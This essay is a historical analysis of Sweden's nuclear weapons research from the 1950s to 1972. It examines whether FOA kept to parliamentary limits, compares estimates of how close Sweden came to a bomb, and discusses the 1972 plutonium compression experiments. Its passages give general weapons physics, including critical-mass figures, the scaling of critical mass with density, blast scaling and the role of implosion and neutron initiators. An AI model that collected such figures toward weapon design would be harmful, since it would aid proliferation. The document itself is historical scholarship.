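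FOA had also asked in May 1958 for permission to join AE in planning criticality experiments. These show how much plutonium is needed to sustain a chain reaction and how it must be arranged, which a weapon designer has to know. The joint group was still working on this in December, five months after parliament rejected L. According to Jonter's 2002 study, the group decided that it needed only some extra measurements with plutonium and tests in a small fast reactor, because scientists had released so much data at a conference in Geneva that year. The conference seems to have affected these plans more than parliament's vote did.

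FOA's annual report for 1959/60 supports this. FOA said it had largely been able to follow its agreed programme, but it expected further delays because civilian nuclear energy was developing slowly. Designing shelters does not require a power reactor, so the delays must have concerned other approved research that depended on AE's reactors, presumably the part that used plutonium.

### Sorting the work by purpose

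Much of FOA's research would not have helped anyone build a bomb. *Den radioaktiva vetenskapen* (The Radioactive Science), by the historian of ideas Fredrik Bertilsson (2022), reviews the articles on radioactivity that FOA published in its own magazine. When the great powers were testing bombs in the atmosphere, FOA measured radioactivity in air and rain so that the authorities could tell whether fallout had reached Sweden, how large an area it covered and whether people had to leave. Its biologists studied how radiation damages living things and how radioactive substances pass through plants, animals and people. It also worked with the agricultural and veterinary colleges, because fallout on pasture ends up in food.

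Bertilsson used only public material and warns that this may make the civilian work look larger than it was, since most of the secret research probably concerned the military. He also notes that FOA was doing research to develop Swedish nuclear weapons while it studied protection.

Research on blast was a little less one-sided. In 1956 and 1957 FOA set off large conventional charges, first at Nausta in northern Sweden, to study shock waves. The largest contained 36 tons of explosive and produced the same pressure at a given distance as a 20-kiloton nuclear weapon would at eight times that distance. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy. Twenty kilotons is about 550 times 36 tons, and the cube root of 550 is just over eight. FOA could therefore test a shelter against a nuclear blast without a nuclear weapon. But an air force could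 use the same figures to work out how large a bomb it needed to destroy a bridge, so even research on effects had some value for a country that wanted the weapon.

The physics of the bomb itself was more fully shared between protection research and weapon design. To estimate the yield and radiation of an enemy's bomb, FOA had to understand how the chain reaction starts and spreads, and a Swedish designer would have begun with the same equations. In the early 1960s FOA supported AE's plan for FR 0, a research reactor that ran at almost no power and used fast neutrons, as a bomb does. AE wanted it to help develop a reactor that would get more energy from natural uranium. FOA could use it to check the calculation methods it would need in a weapons programme, and to replace some of the criticality experiments it had planned in 1958. FR 0 started in 1964, and several FOA researchers joined the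 project.

FOA's work on plutonium metal had a weaker claim to be protection research. Jonter explains that AE studied how to separate plutonium from used fuel so that the plutonium could go back into reactors, while FOA worked on turning plutonium into metal because a weapon needs metal. By 1962/63 FOA was producing the metal in amounts of about a gram. Someone who wanted to understand a Soviet bomb would have reason to learn how the metal behaves, but it is less obvious why they would have to learn to produce it.

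The same goes for the conventional explosives that squeeze the plutonium in a weapon until it can sustain a chain reaction. FOA's plans for 1965/66 included making and testing such charges and developing ways to manufacture them. Jonter lists this under "pure protection research," because the stated aim was to analyse the kinds of weapon an enemy might have. If that category includes developing ways to manufacture weapon components, it excludes very little weapons work.

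FOA also answered questions about weapons that Sweden might use. Around 1960 it gave the aircraft maker SAAB the external dimensions of a 50-kiloton device for a study of a ground-based missile. When the commander of the army asked how narrow a nuclear artillery shell could be, FOA replied that a gun of 15-centimetre calibre could fire one weighing 40 kilograms, but not too far, because the shells would scatter. A defender might also want to know whether enemy guns of that size could fire nuclear shells, but the dimensions given to SAAB had no such defensive use because the missile was to be Swedish.

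Some studies had no protective use that anyone has explained. They examined which reactor should make plutonium for Swedish weapons, where to get heavy water that was not subject to inspection, and what the plants would cost. FOA and AE discussed these questions at a meeting in October 1960, five months after the directive. AE's managing director, Harry Brynielsson, said of a Swedish heavy-water plant, "A civilian need for such plant does not exist for the time being." Sweden could buy heavy water from the United States far more cheaply for peaceful use, so the only reason to build the plant was to make weapons.

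They also discussed a reprocessing plant, which would cost about 60 million kronor. Magnusson said the military was unlikely to pay for it, even if it could be useful for protection research. His remark suggests how far FOA had stretched that term. The plant also had a civilian use, because AE wanted to recycle plutonium in its power reactors. In a later book chapter, *The Development of a Latent Capability to Produce Nuclear Weapons, 1945–59*, Jonter describes weapons research as integrated into the civilian nuclear programme. Much of the work a bomb required could therefore go ahead as energy research rather than protection research.

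### The plutonium studies

Jonter's main example of FOA exceeding its limits is the set of reports that AE wrote for it in 1960. FOA ordered them in September 1959, fourteen months after parliament turned down the L-programme. It wanted AE to update its report of 1 July 1958 on reactors for weapons-grade plutonium. That report had been part of the basis for FOA's two programmes, and it had assumed that no more than 2 per cent of the plutonium would be plutonium-240. FOA now asked for an alternative with up to 3.5 per cent. The reactor was to make 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for six bombs at the 6 kilograms each that FOA had assumed in 1955.

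The rule as it stood in September 1959 probably allowed this reactor study, since it was not weapon design. The ban on information for manufacture came later, so the case against FOA depends on the dates. The fiscal year ran from 1 July.

| Date | Event | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| September 1959 | FOA orders new studies of weapons-grade plutonium | 1958 bill |
| 28 April 1960 | AE compares a weapons-only reactor with one that also produces energy | 1958 bill |
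| 5 May 1960 | The government issues its directive for 1960/61 | 1958 bill, with the ban to follow |
| 20 June 1960 | AE reports on a Swedish plutonium factory | 1958 bill, with the ban to follow |
| 17 November 1960 | AE adds new cost calculations to its April report | Ban on information for manufacture |
| 13 April 1961 | FOA orders a study of weapons-grade plutonium from the Marviken reactor | Ban on information for manufacture |
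| September 1961 | AE reports on Marviken, with rough costs | Ban on information for manufacture |
| August 1962 | FOA orders another study of Marviken | 1958 bill only |

The factory report is weak evidence of whether FOA obeyed the directive. In 2001 Jonter gave it two dates, 20 June and 23 August 1960, under the same archive number, but in his 2002 study he gives only the June date. If June is right, AE finished the report before the fiscal year covered by the directive began. Even if the government meant the ban to take effect at once, FOA would have had only about six weeks to stop work it had ordered eight months earlier.

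The report was also less specific than Jonter first suggested. In 2001 he wrote that AE had supplied the "exact localisation" of plutonium production, but in 2002 he described a brief study by Erik Haeffner, AE's head of chemistry, who had not yet settled on a site. Haeffner estimated that 30 chemists and technicians would need nine months to plan the plant and that building it would take about two and a half years. The plant would process fuel from Sweden's civilian reactors and produce plutonium as oxide, for new reactor fuel, or as metal. AE first proposed a site, Sannäs on the west coast, in a more detailed plan of April 1962.

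The other reports from 1960 support the charge more strongly. AE found that weapons plutonium would be cheaper from a reactor built only for that purpose. A reactor that also supplied heat would need such frequent fuel changes that its heat would cost more than heat from oil. AE also raised its 1958 estimate of the cost of a weapons-only reactor programme by 25 to 30 per cent. None of these findings helps to protect anyone from a Soviet bomb. But the reports were still secret in 2002, so Jonter had to rely on descriptions in the background papers to Forssberg's inquiry, which had cleared FOA.

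The strongest evidence against FOA is its letter of 13 April 1961, which Jonter reports without emphasis. In it, FOA asked AE to find out what it would take to make weapons-grade plutonium at Marviken, a large heavy-water power reactor that was still being planned. AE replied in September with rough costs for production and reprocessing. FOA's request was a new order, placed in the tenth month of the ban, rather than an old one it had failed to cancel. It is hard to see how the directive could have allowed FOA to seek technical and economic information about making the main ingredient of a bomb.

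### Ways round the ban

One possible defence of FOA is that it was only passing on questions from the Supreme Commander, whom the directive did not bind. He did sponsor two large studies in this period. His working party drafted a paper on Swedish nuclear arms in May 1961, and a second group, with FOA closely involved, reported in February 1962.

Andersson's refusal of the 5.6 million kronor counts against this defence. FOA had applied for the money at the Supreme Commander's request, as Andersson noted. If such a request had been enough to exempt the work from the limits, Andersson would have had no reason to cite the government's 1958 position against it. But he may have meant only that parliament's research money must not pay for such work, and that the Supreme Commander was free to find the information in other ways. It would help to know whose budget paid AE.

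The other defence is that the directive banned research and not advice, so FOA's experts could pass on what they already knew. This works fairly well for the artillery shell, whose size FOA could probably work out from what it knew, but badly for the plutonium studies, because FOA and AE did not have the figures and had to calculate them. The directive expressly mentioned economic information, which people normally produce by calculating costs, so that part of the ban would have prohibited nothing if costing a factory counted as engineering and not research.

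Neither defence covers AE's own work, but AE did not need one because the directive did not apply to a civilian company. AE had also agreed in 1949 to keep FOA informed of its results. When AE planned the plant at Sannäs in 1962, it calculated that the plant could separate 270 kilograms of plutonium a year at 78 kronor a gram. AE could do that study for the energy programme, although FOA could hardly have ordered it for a weapon while the ban was in force. Because the directive bound only FOA, it did not restrict most of the work on materials.

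Jonter suspects the ban was a formality, and all this points that way, but the Supreme Commander's group treated it as a real restriction. In its February 1962 report, the group complained that it could study some pure design details only partially under the protection programme. It said it urgently needed permission to do more and asked the government to remove the restrictions step by step. It had little reason to ask for this if FOA could already do whatever it liked. The ban seems to have held back the detailed design of the device but done little to stop studies of how to make the plutonium, which is odd because its wording was aimed at manufacture.

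The ban disappeared five months after that report. The timing suggests that the government gave the group part of what it wanted, though the government's reasons are unknown. In August 1962, a few weeks into the new fiscal year, FOA ordered another study of weapons-grade plutonium from Marviken. In April 1963 it asked for one covering 80 or 160 kilograms a year, two to four times the amount in its 1959 order. With the ban gone, FOA no longer had to worry about whether such studies counted as research or for whom it was requesting them.

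Under the sentence in the 1958 bill, FOA's device work is more questionable than its plutonium studies. In its application for 1965/66, FOA gave priority to a research area called "nuclear explosive devices" and reported that it had designed a miniature neutron source. In a bomb, a neutron source starts the chain reaction at the right moment. Forssberg could reply that FOA needed to understand this step to predict what an enemy's weapon would do, and no one can show that he is wrong without the design papers. But designing a small version of the component comes closer to research "aimed directly" at a weapon than any of AE's reactor calculations, and FOA did it without the vote that the government had promised parliament.

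## How far Sweden was from a bomb, and why the option lapsed

The estimated date for a Swedish bomb slipped by several years between 1955 and 1965. Torsten Magnusson's figures from November 1955 implied that Sweden could have a weapon between 1963 and 1965 if it went ahead at once. The military's figures from 1965 pointed to 1970 or 1971. By the mid-1960s FOA could make plutonium metal by the gram and had designed a miniature neutron source, but Sweden still had no supply of weapons-grade plutonium, and the civilian programme was no longer expected to provide one.

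### The estimates

Jonter took the official estimates from FOA's archive and the background papers to Forssberg's inquiry. They appear here with Larsson's figure and Jonter's own. Where an estimate gives only a number of years, the implied date is that many years after the estimate or decision.

| Estimate | Time to a first weapon | Implied date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOA, November 1955 | 8 to 10 years, perhaps two fewer if hurried | 1961 to 1965 | Three to five weapons a year |
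| FOA, July 1958 | Prototype in 1966 | 1966 | Decision in July 1959 |
| Supreme Commander's group, February 1962 | First device in 1972 | 1972, or 1968 to 1969 if Sweden ordered heavy water almost at once | Plutonium from the civilian programme |
| Military, 1963 | 7 years from a decision | 1970 | Dual-purpose reactor still under consideration |
| Military, 1965 | 5.5 years from a decision | 1970 or 1971 | Reactor designed only for plutonium, 100 weapons |
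| Larsson, 1985 | Six months from a decision in 1965 | 1965 or 1966 | All preparations complete |
| Jonter, 2001 | Probably within two years | 1967 or 1968 | Sweden's expertise and plants in 1965, including planned ones |

Much of the delay in the expected date of a Swedish bomb came from postponing the decision to build one. Between 1955 and 1965, the expected time from a decision to a bomb fell from eight or ten years to five and a half. Ten years of research had therefore shortened the wait by at most four and a half years.

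The work also met real delays. In 1957 FOA wanted 10 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium by 1963, but a year later it did not expect to have that much until 1965. It had learned that it could obtain plutonium only as a chemical compound, so its metallurgists would first have to work out how to turn it into metal. By 1962 the Supreme Commander's group was blaming the slow civilian programme for pushing the first device back to 1972, and said that a programme purely for weapons would be considerably faster.

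### What each estimate counted

Larsson's estimate of six months and the military's of five and a half years both start from a decision in 1965. They differ because Larsson assumed that Sweden already had everything it needed, while the military included the time to get the plutonium.

Getting the nuclear material had always been the slow part. In its first study, in 1948, FOA allowed two years to set up uranium mining and processing, five to ten years to produce 500 to 1,000 tonnes of uranium, and one year to make finished bombs. In May 1961, the Supreme Commander's working party judged that Sweden already knew enough to make a rough first device if it had the plutonium. The group that reported in February 1962 was slightly more cautious, saying that it could not yet describe the physics of the explosion in detail but thought it understood enough to plan, at least roughly, for a device of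 5 to 50 kilotons.

Jonter rejects Larsson's figure because Sweden would still have had to build a reprocessing plant and acquire enough uranium and heavy water that was free of international inspection. But he agrees that Sweden could technically have made a first device if it had had enough weapons-grade plutonium. Six months might therefore be a fair guess at how long FOA would have needed to build one bomb if someone had supplied the plutonium, which nobody was going to do.

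It also matters whether an estimate is for one bomb or an arsenal. One bomb needed about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the military wanted 100 bombs, which needed about 600 kilograms. The weapons reactor that AE had studied for FOA would have made 40 kilograms a year, so it would have taken 15 years to make enough for all of them. Most official estimates give the date when a programme to build an arsenal would produce its first bomb, so they include the time to build plants far larger than one bomb would require.

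Better knowledge reduced the estimated amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Jonter's 2010 article reports that FOA put it at 36 to 72 kilograms in 1948 and 8 to 15 in 1953. Until the summer of 1955, FOA expected to need at least 10 kilograms. Critical mass calculations released at the Geneva conference then allowed Magnusson to lower the figure to 6. The plutonium thought necessary for one bomb in 1948 would now have been enough for six to twelve. This reduction was probably the largest single step towards a Swedish bomb, and it came mostly from foreign data.

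### Two years or five and a half

Jonter's estimate is harder to reconcile with the military's, because he, too, means the first device in a series. He argues that by 1965 Sweden had reached the highest of Meyer's three levels of latent capability, at most two years from a first device. That level requires either a uranium enrichment plant, or a plutonium-producing reactor plus a reprocessing plant or a "hot cell," a shielded room where operators handle intensely radioactive material by remote control.

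Sweden had no enrichment plant. It had a reactor at Ågesta that could make plutonium, but no reprocessing plant. AE had separated small amounts of plutonium in laboratories and in a pilot plant at Studsvik, which might meet Meyer's condition on a generous reading, but the amounts were far too small for a bomb. AE calculated in 1958 that a weapons reactor would use 60 to 70 tonnes of uranium a year to make 40 kilograms of plutonium. At that ratio, Sweden would have had to reprocess nine or ten tonnes of used fuel to get enough plutonium for one device. When AE's chemists first separated a visible amount of plutonium in 1955, they got 1.5 milligrams from half a kilogram of uranium.

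The time needed to build a full reprocessing plant is almost enough on its own to rule out a Swedish bomb within two years. Haeffner's 1960 estimate for AE was more than three years, including planning, and the Supreme Commander's working party allowed four. Jonter refers to plants "that could be used or were being planned," but having a reprocessing plant already planned would not have saved Sweden much more than the nine months Haeffner allowed for planning.

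Meyer's middle level, two or three years, seems to fit Sweden in 1965 better, but it is still much shorter than the five and a half years the military expected. The two figures may describe programmes of different sizes, since Meyer required only about one device a year and the Swedish plan was for 100 devices. The officers were also about to ask for money to shorten the wait, which gave them a reason not to make it look short.

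A reasonable estimate for one bomb lies between the two. If Sweden had decided in 1965 to run Ågesta for plutonium while building a small reprocessing plant, the plant would have been the slowest part, and the first device might have taken about four years. This assumes that the plant worked from the start and that Sweden found heavy water it was free to use for weapons. This approach would also have been a poor way to make 100 weapons.

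The same doubt applies to Jonter's claim that Sweden reached latent capability in 1955. A country meets Meyer's lowest level if it could build a first device within six years, and Jonter writes that Sweden could, according to Magnusson's study. But Magnusson estimated eight to ten years, which comes to six only if we take the lower figure and subtract the two years he thought Sweden might save by hurrying. Jonter replies that Sweden already had a research reactor and skilled staff, and that a firm decision would have brought more people and money to the remaining problems. He may be right, but even then Sweden only just qualified in 1955.

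### Plutonium and heavy water

In the 1960s FOA had about 600 grams of plutonium, a tenth of what one device required. It had borrowed it from another European country, and by Forssberg's account none of it was weapons-grade. In 1957 FOA had calculated that it would need half a kilogram of new plutonium a week from the middle of 1961, or about 26 kilograms a year, but it used only 0.7 kilograms in its entire history.

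The 600 grams do not include the plutonium AE held for its own research. From 1963, the used fuel at Ågesta also contained plutonium, but Sweden had no reprocessing plant to separate it.

AE bought land for a reprocessing plant at Sannäs but had no commercial reason to hurry. The 1962 group thought the civilian programme would not need one before 1975. Sweden was also a partner in Eurochemic, a European company building a reprocessing plant at Mol in Belgium. Haeffner had worked there as a manager from 1958 to 1960, and AE expected that Swedish fuel could go to Mol. This was useful for the energy programme, but it meant that only the military needed a Swedish plant. The working party admitted in 1961 that it would be difficult to persuade the civilian side to pay for an all-Swedish plant. It also acknowledged that if AE waited to learn from the Belgian plant, a Swedish one could not be ready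 before 1968 or 1969.

Sweden was also short of heavy water. In early 1959, according to Jonter's 2002 study, it had 36 tonnes, 10 from Norway and 26 from the United States. AE calculated that it would need another 70.5 inspection-free tonnes in 1963. The American contract placed no specific restrictions on the 26 tonnes, so AE counted them as inspection-free. But Sweden had promised in a 1956 agreement not to use American nuclear material for weapons, and the working party concluded that Ågesta would need Norwegian or other unrestricted heavy water before it could make plutonium for a bomb.

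After the group reported in 1962, the Defence Staff counted 50 tonnes of heavy water in the country that was not subject to inspection, and thought a weapons programme needed 50 more. If the first 50 tonnes included the 26 from the United States, Sweden could use only 24 for a bomb without breaking its word.

The officers were a little optimistic in believing they could get the rest without much delay. In 1953 Sigvard Eklund had put Norway's output at 7 tonnes a year, with room to grow to 15, and even at the higher rate 50 tonnes would have taken more than three years. But Norway was willing to sell for sensitive purposes, since it agreed in 1959 to supply Israel's Dimona reactor. Sweden could also have made its own heavy water, but in 1954 Magnusson had put the cost at 1.5 million kronor a tonne, against 1 million for Norwegian water. AE built a pilot plant at Kvarntorp but gave up the project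 in 1961.

Uranium was less of a problem. AE designed its works at Ranstad to produce 120 tonnes a year, almost twice what a weapons reactor would have used. Ranstad began trial operation in 1965 and produced about 213 tonnes in total, enough to run such a reactor for a little over three years.

### Ågesta and Marviken

The plan to get plutonium from the civilian programme depended on two reactors. Ågesta, a small heavy-water reactor south of Stockholm, started in July 1963. It ran on natural uranium and supplied 55 megawatts of heat to the suburb of Farsta and 10 megawatts of electricity. The Supreme Commander's working party thought the reactor could make 18 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year if the operators changed the fuel twice as often as usual. The working party judged this enough for two devices a year, although at 6 kilograms each it would have been enough for three.

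Ågesta could not be refuelled while it was running, so the operators would have had to shut it down repeatedly to get weapons-grade plutonium, losing heat and electricity each time. Its low output was a bigger problem. At two devices a year, it would have needed 50 years to supply the 100 weapons the military wanted. The group that reported in February 1962 dropped Ågesta because it would produce too little plutonium and cost too much to run.

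Instead, the group chose Marviken, a much larger reactor that AE and the state power company, Vattenfall, were planning near Norrköping. At first it looked like a good choice, because AE intended to use natural uranium and to change the fuel without stopping the reactor. AE wanted to refuel this way to make electricity cheaper, but it would also have suited a weapons programme.

But AE and its partners kept changing the design for reasons that had nothing to do with weapons. As oil became cheaper and more plentiful, Swedish nuclear power seemed less urgent, and they postponed Marviken's planned start from 1963 to 1968. In 1962, the year the group recommended it, they switched to a design that boiled the heavy water directly, which avoided the need for expensive heat exchangers. They also wanted to superheat the steam, which would give more power but carried safety risks. The engineers thought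 they could manage these risks with enriched uranium but not with natural uranium, which parliament had decided Marviken should use.

In 1964 AE ordered 40 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium from Britain for Marviken, the reactor that the planners had chosen for the bomb. It also imported 180 tonnes of heavy water for the reactor from the United States. The Defence Staff had foreseen this reliance on foreign supplies. It noted that Sweden could load natural uranium later, but that this would cause delays, cost far more and be almost impossible to hide.

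Marviken never ran. In 1969 AE's engineers concluded that the superheating system was unsafe, and removing it would have cost 40 million kronor and delayed the start by about two years. Sweden abandoned the project in May 1970. If the government had approved the bomb in 1962 and relied on Marviken, it would probably have had to start again with another reactor.

### Cheap American uranium

Sweden had settled on natural uranium when it could not buy enriched uranium. After the Geneva conference of 1955, the United States began offering friendly countries enriched uranium and complete reactors at favourable prices. It also contributed $350,000 to a Swedish research reactor at Studsvik. In return, Sweden had to accept inspections and promise to use the materials only for peaceful purposes.

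In 1959 the government's Delegation for Atomic Energy Issues calculated that Swedish uranium would cost 70 per cent more than American. Its members from private industry wanted to import American uranium and accept the inspections, but the majority still favoured Ranstad because it would make Sweden self-sufficient. American prices continued to fall. In 1965 a private power consortium ordered Sweden's first commercial reactor, at Oskarshamn. The reactor used ordinary water and therefore needed enriched fuel. The next year the United States guaranteed enough uranium for Sweden's first six power reactors until 1996, again for peaceful use only.

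Some of the Swedes involved suspected that the Americans had cut the price of enriched uranium to stop countries like theirs from building bombs. When Rydberg put this to Seaborg in January 1963, Seaborg denied it and said he found it hard to understand why Sweden still wanted to use natural uranium when enriched uranium was so cheap. Jonter presumes that the low prices were part of American policy, because the US National Security Council had decided in 1960 to try to keep Sweden from acquiring nuclear weapons capability. The timing does not quite fit, since in his 2002 study he dates a drastic price cut to the end of the 1950s, before that decision. But American officials had been trying to keep Sweden from getting the bomb since the 1940s, and they could easily have had both commercial and political reasons for the price.

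Ljunggren's 1945 plan to get weapon material as a by-product of civilian power worked only as long as the energy industry wanted the kind of reactor needed for a bomb. Once enriched uranium became cheap, the industry had little reason to pay more for reactors that kept a weapons option open. Parliament's limits on FOA, which did not bind AE, had very little to do with the loss of that option.

### The refusal of 1966

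The officers had understood this by 1965. In the Supreme Commander's defence study of that year they asked only for freedom of action to continue, not for nuclear weapons. But they complained that the policy had become too vague for rational planning. At meetings in March and May they argued that the civilian programme now took no account of a possible weapon and that Sweden would have to prepare for one separately. They wanted to design the plants in advance and stockpile raw materials such as heavy water, at a total cost of about 50 million kronor. This was less than 3 per cent of the 1,950 million they expected 100 weapons to cost, including aircraft or missiles to carry them.

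Late in 1965 the chief of the Defence Staff asked FOA for research plans on these lines. He added that if the government and parliament refused, they might have to consider whether FOA's nuclear research should shrink. FOA applied for 6 million kronor. In the budget for 1966 the defence minister said that advanced nuclear weapons research was still essential, but not the kind FOA had proposed. With parliament's agreement, the government granted 3 million for other purposes, such as long-term defence planning and comparing different kinds of defence.

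Jonter treats the refusal as the practical end of Sweden's nuclear weapons plans, even though Sweden did not formally renounce the weapons in 1966. He reasons that without the preparations, Sweden could no longer have built nuclear weapons at a reasonable cost or in a reasonable time. FOA seems to have agreed. By the Defence Staff's figures, nuclear weapons fell from 26.5 per cent of FOA's research in 1965/66 to 20 per cent two years later, and at a planning conference in March 1967 FOA's managers described freedom of action as obsolete. The laboratories were then phased out.

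Jonter's two studies differ on how much the refusal damaged the option. In 2001 he wrote that parliament's decision kept Ranstad from becoming a major uranium producer and led AE to drop its reprocessing plant. In 2002, after working in AE's archives and interviewing its former managers, he gave commercial reasons for both. Imported uranium was cheaper, a reprocessing plant had to be very large to pay for itself, and foreign companies were beginning to offer reprocessing. The later explanation is more convincing because AE had never planned either project only for the military, and the option seems to have been failing already when the government refused to rescue it.

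### Why Sweden gave up

In 2010 Jonter gave four reasons why the option lapsed: public opposition to nuclear weapons was growing, civilian nuclear power conflicted with freedom of action, the United States discouraged a Swedish bomb, and international norms against the spread of nuclear weapons were strengthening. He did not list cost separately, though it is the most obvious explanation for a small country.

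Sweden could probably have afforded the bomb. The 1962 group calculated that 100 weapons would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, or 2.7 per cent if it spread the work over about 15 years from 1964/65. It thought Sweden could do this without serious cuts to other weapons. The group wanted Sweden to have the bomb, so its figures may be low, but the military's total in 1965 was of the same order. Cost explains the refusal in 1966 even less well, because the government spent half of the 6 million kronor on other defence research, so it evidently objected to the purpose.

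Who would pay mattered more than the total cost. As long as the plutonium came from power reactors, most of the spending could appear in the energy budget and nobody had to vote for a bomb. A reactor built only for plutonium might have been a cheaper way to make weapons, as AE had found several times. But the government could hardly have called it energy policy or protection research, so it would have had to ask parliament openly for the decision it had avoided since 1958.

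Public opposition probably also had its greatest effect here. If Jonter is right that ministers avoided asking parliament to widen FOA's research because they expected a refusal, opponents of the bomb did not need a majority for renouncing it. The option grew weaker every year without a next step, so it was enough that ministers were afraid to propose one.

American policy worked mainly through the energy industry. Cheap fuel gave AE, Vattenfall and the private companies a good reason to accept inspections, and each agreement gave Sweden more to lose by building a bomb. The Defence Staff's worry about switching Marviken to natural uranium suggests that officers took the potential loss seriously even when they believed the switch was technically possible.

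The strengthening of international norms is harder to date. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, more than two years after the government refused the preparations, so the treaty cannot explain the refusal. But the prospect of an agreement may have influenced Swedish leaders well before there was a treaty to sign. In 1962 even the Supreme Commander's group, which wanted the weapons, said Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy the plants if states agreed on an international ban. In 2010 Jonter dated the abandonment to 1968 instead of 1966, his earlier date, which gives the treaty a larger role.

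The military's interest had also weakened by 1965. Paul Cole argues that Swedish planners came to see a small arsenal as something that would attract attacks. This would help explain the change, but it does not appear in the budget papers that Jonter cites. By then, the officers were asking ministers to spend money and risk political support for a weapon that the ministers had not asked for.

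## What continued after 1968

In the 1968 defence bill, the government said openly that acquiring nuclear weapons was not in Sweden's interest, as its refusal two years earlier had implied. Parliament passed the bill, which ended the policy of freedom of action. Jonter notes that this did not rule out the weapons for good, since in theory Sweden could still reverse the decision. Signing the NPT that August made a reversal much harder, and he considers the possibility gone once Sweden ratified the treaty in January 1970. But FOA continued to work with plutonium until 1972, and some of its last experiments used explosives to compress the metal. Those experiments are the best reason to suspect that Sweden gave up the policy but kept the ability to build a bomb quickly.

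### The wind-down

The bill mainly ended the design part of FOA's nuclear research, because nobody needed information for a Swedish weapon any more. Some protection studies were to grow, especially those on the blast and heat of nuclear explosions. From 1968 FOA deliberately moved people and equipment from nuclear weapons work to materials research. In 1971 it retrained Department 4, which handled atomic physics and nuclear weapons, and renamed it "atomic protection engineering."

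Department 4's share of FOA's budget fell from 22 per cent in 1968/69 to 15 per cent by January 1972. The Defence Staff's figures, which had already fallen to 20 per cent in 1967/68, probably measure something else, because a rise to 22 per cent the following year would be odd during a wind-down. Staff numbers fell faster than the budget. A chart from FOA's own history, reprinted by Jonter, shows that nuclear weapons researchers made up 23 per cent of the workforce at the peak and only a few per cent by about 1990.

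Department 4 kept about two-thirds of its share of the budget after the design work stopped. If protection had been merely a name for weapon design, the department should have shrunk to very little. Its continued funding supports Forssberg and Jonter's view that most of the research really was about protection. This evidence is not conclusive, because closing laboratories also costs money and a share of the budget does not show how the total changed.

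FOA's joint plutonium research with the civilian company AE took longer to end. Jonter's 2002 study describes this co-operation after 1968 as mainly pure protection research. In 1970 the two organisations began preparing to close it down. Jonter reports that they wanted to move as many of FOA's plutonium staff as possible to AE, and that FOA would then hire AE as a consultant on plutonium questions. The joint group continued working until July 1972.

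FOA's annual report for 1971/72 stated that the plutonium experiments at Ursvik had ended. Staff had decontaminated the laboratories, and the Swedish Radiation Protection Institute had inspected them. Removing the equipment took until 1974, according to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Kartläggning av äldre anläggningar där radioaktivt material har lagrats eller hanterats* (2013), a survey of old sites that stored or handled radioactive material. Ursvik had about 60 sealed boxes for handling radioactive substances such as plutonium. FOA gave a few to Chalmers University of Technology and sent the rest to AE's research site at Studsvik as waste.

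### The plutonium explosions

When Larsson's articles appeared in 1985, FOA confirmed that it had set off ten explosions involving plutonium in 1972. According to the Los Angeles Times, FOA said the experiments studied the effects of conventional explosives on plutonium, and that the plutonium itself had not detonated.

FOA was certainly right that there had been no nuclear explosion. Folkkampanjen's *The Swedish Nuclear Strategy* is hostile to FOA, but it puts the amounts at only five to ten grams of plutonium and some tens of grams of explosive for each explosion. The Radiation Safety Authority gives a similar figure of about ten grams of plutonium. FOA estimated that a bomb needed about 6 kilograms, at least 600 times as much. Folkkampanjen dates the series from 1971 to February 1972, so FOA began it at least a year after Sweden ratified the NPT.

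The purpose of the experiments is harder to establish. Folkkampanjen writes that FOA wanted to measure how the volume of plutonium changes under pressure. Designers need to know this to work out how much plutonium an implosion bomb requires, and FOA's design team had chosen that type early on, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). When the explosives push the plutonium atoms closer together, a neutron is more likely to hit one before escaping, so less plutonium will sustain a chain reaction. The amount needed falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts it to a quarter.

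Someone estimating the power of a Soviet bomb would want the same figure, which is the best argument for calling the experiments protection research. FOA fired the charges inside sealed steel boxes, and the Radiation Safety Authority describes the work as metallurgical experiments that compressed the plutonium. FOA's public description was accurate, but it suggested a different purpose, such as studying how ordinary explosives scatter plutonium in an accident, and it left out what made the experiments interesting to a weapon designer.

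Folkkampanjen goes further, and exaggerates, by calling such tests the final stage before exploding a nuclear bomb. A designer would use the results to work out the weapon's dimensions and would then have to test a full-size assembly, with another metal in place of the plutonium. The campaign also writes that certain people, whom it does not name, feared Sweden would become one of the few European countries without nuclear weapons. In 1972 the only European countries with nuclear weapons were the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

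The accounts also disagree about the plutonium. Folkkampanjen describes it as weapons-grade and quotes an official admission that Sweden had "not more than 110 grams," imported from France and Britain. Forssberg gives a different grade, and Jonter puts the amount at about 600 grams. Ten explosions would have used 50 to 100 grams, so the smaller figure may refer only to the plutonium for these experiments. The grade is weak evidence of what FOA intended, because plutonium isotopes compress in almost the same way.

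The Radiation Safety Authority's survey gives the most innocent explanation, which is that nuclear weapons research stopped in 1968 but some work continued until 1972 to complete existing projects, and possibly to let researchers finish their dissertations. This fits the dates fairly well. FOA was about to give up its plutonium, and in May 1972, three months after the last explosion, it held a two-day conference at which the plutonium researchers passed on what they had learned. FOA published the lectures as an internal report the following January.

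FOA also acquired 81 grams of uranium-235 at about 93 per cent enrichment in 1971 and kept it until 1972. This new acquisition is harder to explain as the completion of old projects. The amount was too small for a uranium bomb, which needs many kilograms. Sweden had also based all its plans on plutonium and had no obvious need for highly enriched uranium. Jonter says only that the small amounts of nuclear material FOA kept were for its continuing protection research.

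In 1971 FOA acquired 110 kilograms of depleted uranium, which it used in research until 1985. Depleted uranium, the material left after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235, is a dense metal with conventional military uses, including armour-piercing ammunition. A laboratory moving into materials research might well want it. It can also stand in for plutonium in explosive tests. Arms Control Wonk reports that FOA's designers had checked their earlier calculations with substitute materials, but no account connects the 1971 purchase with such tests.

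In his chapter on these years, Jonter calls Forssberg's picture of the wind-down correct, but he does not mention the explosions, so his judgement does not cover them. The most useful missing fact is when FOA planned them. If they were left over from the work on explosive charges in its plans for 1965/66, the Radiation Safety Authority's explanation is probably right. If someone approved a new series in 1970 or 1971, it is much harder to see why a laboratory that was giving up plutonium needed to know how the metal compresses. In 1985 FOA said the government had approved the research, but the published accounts do not record who approved it or when.

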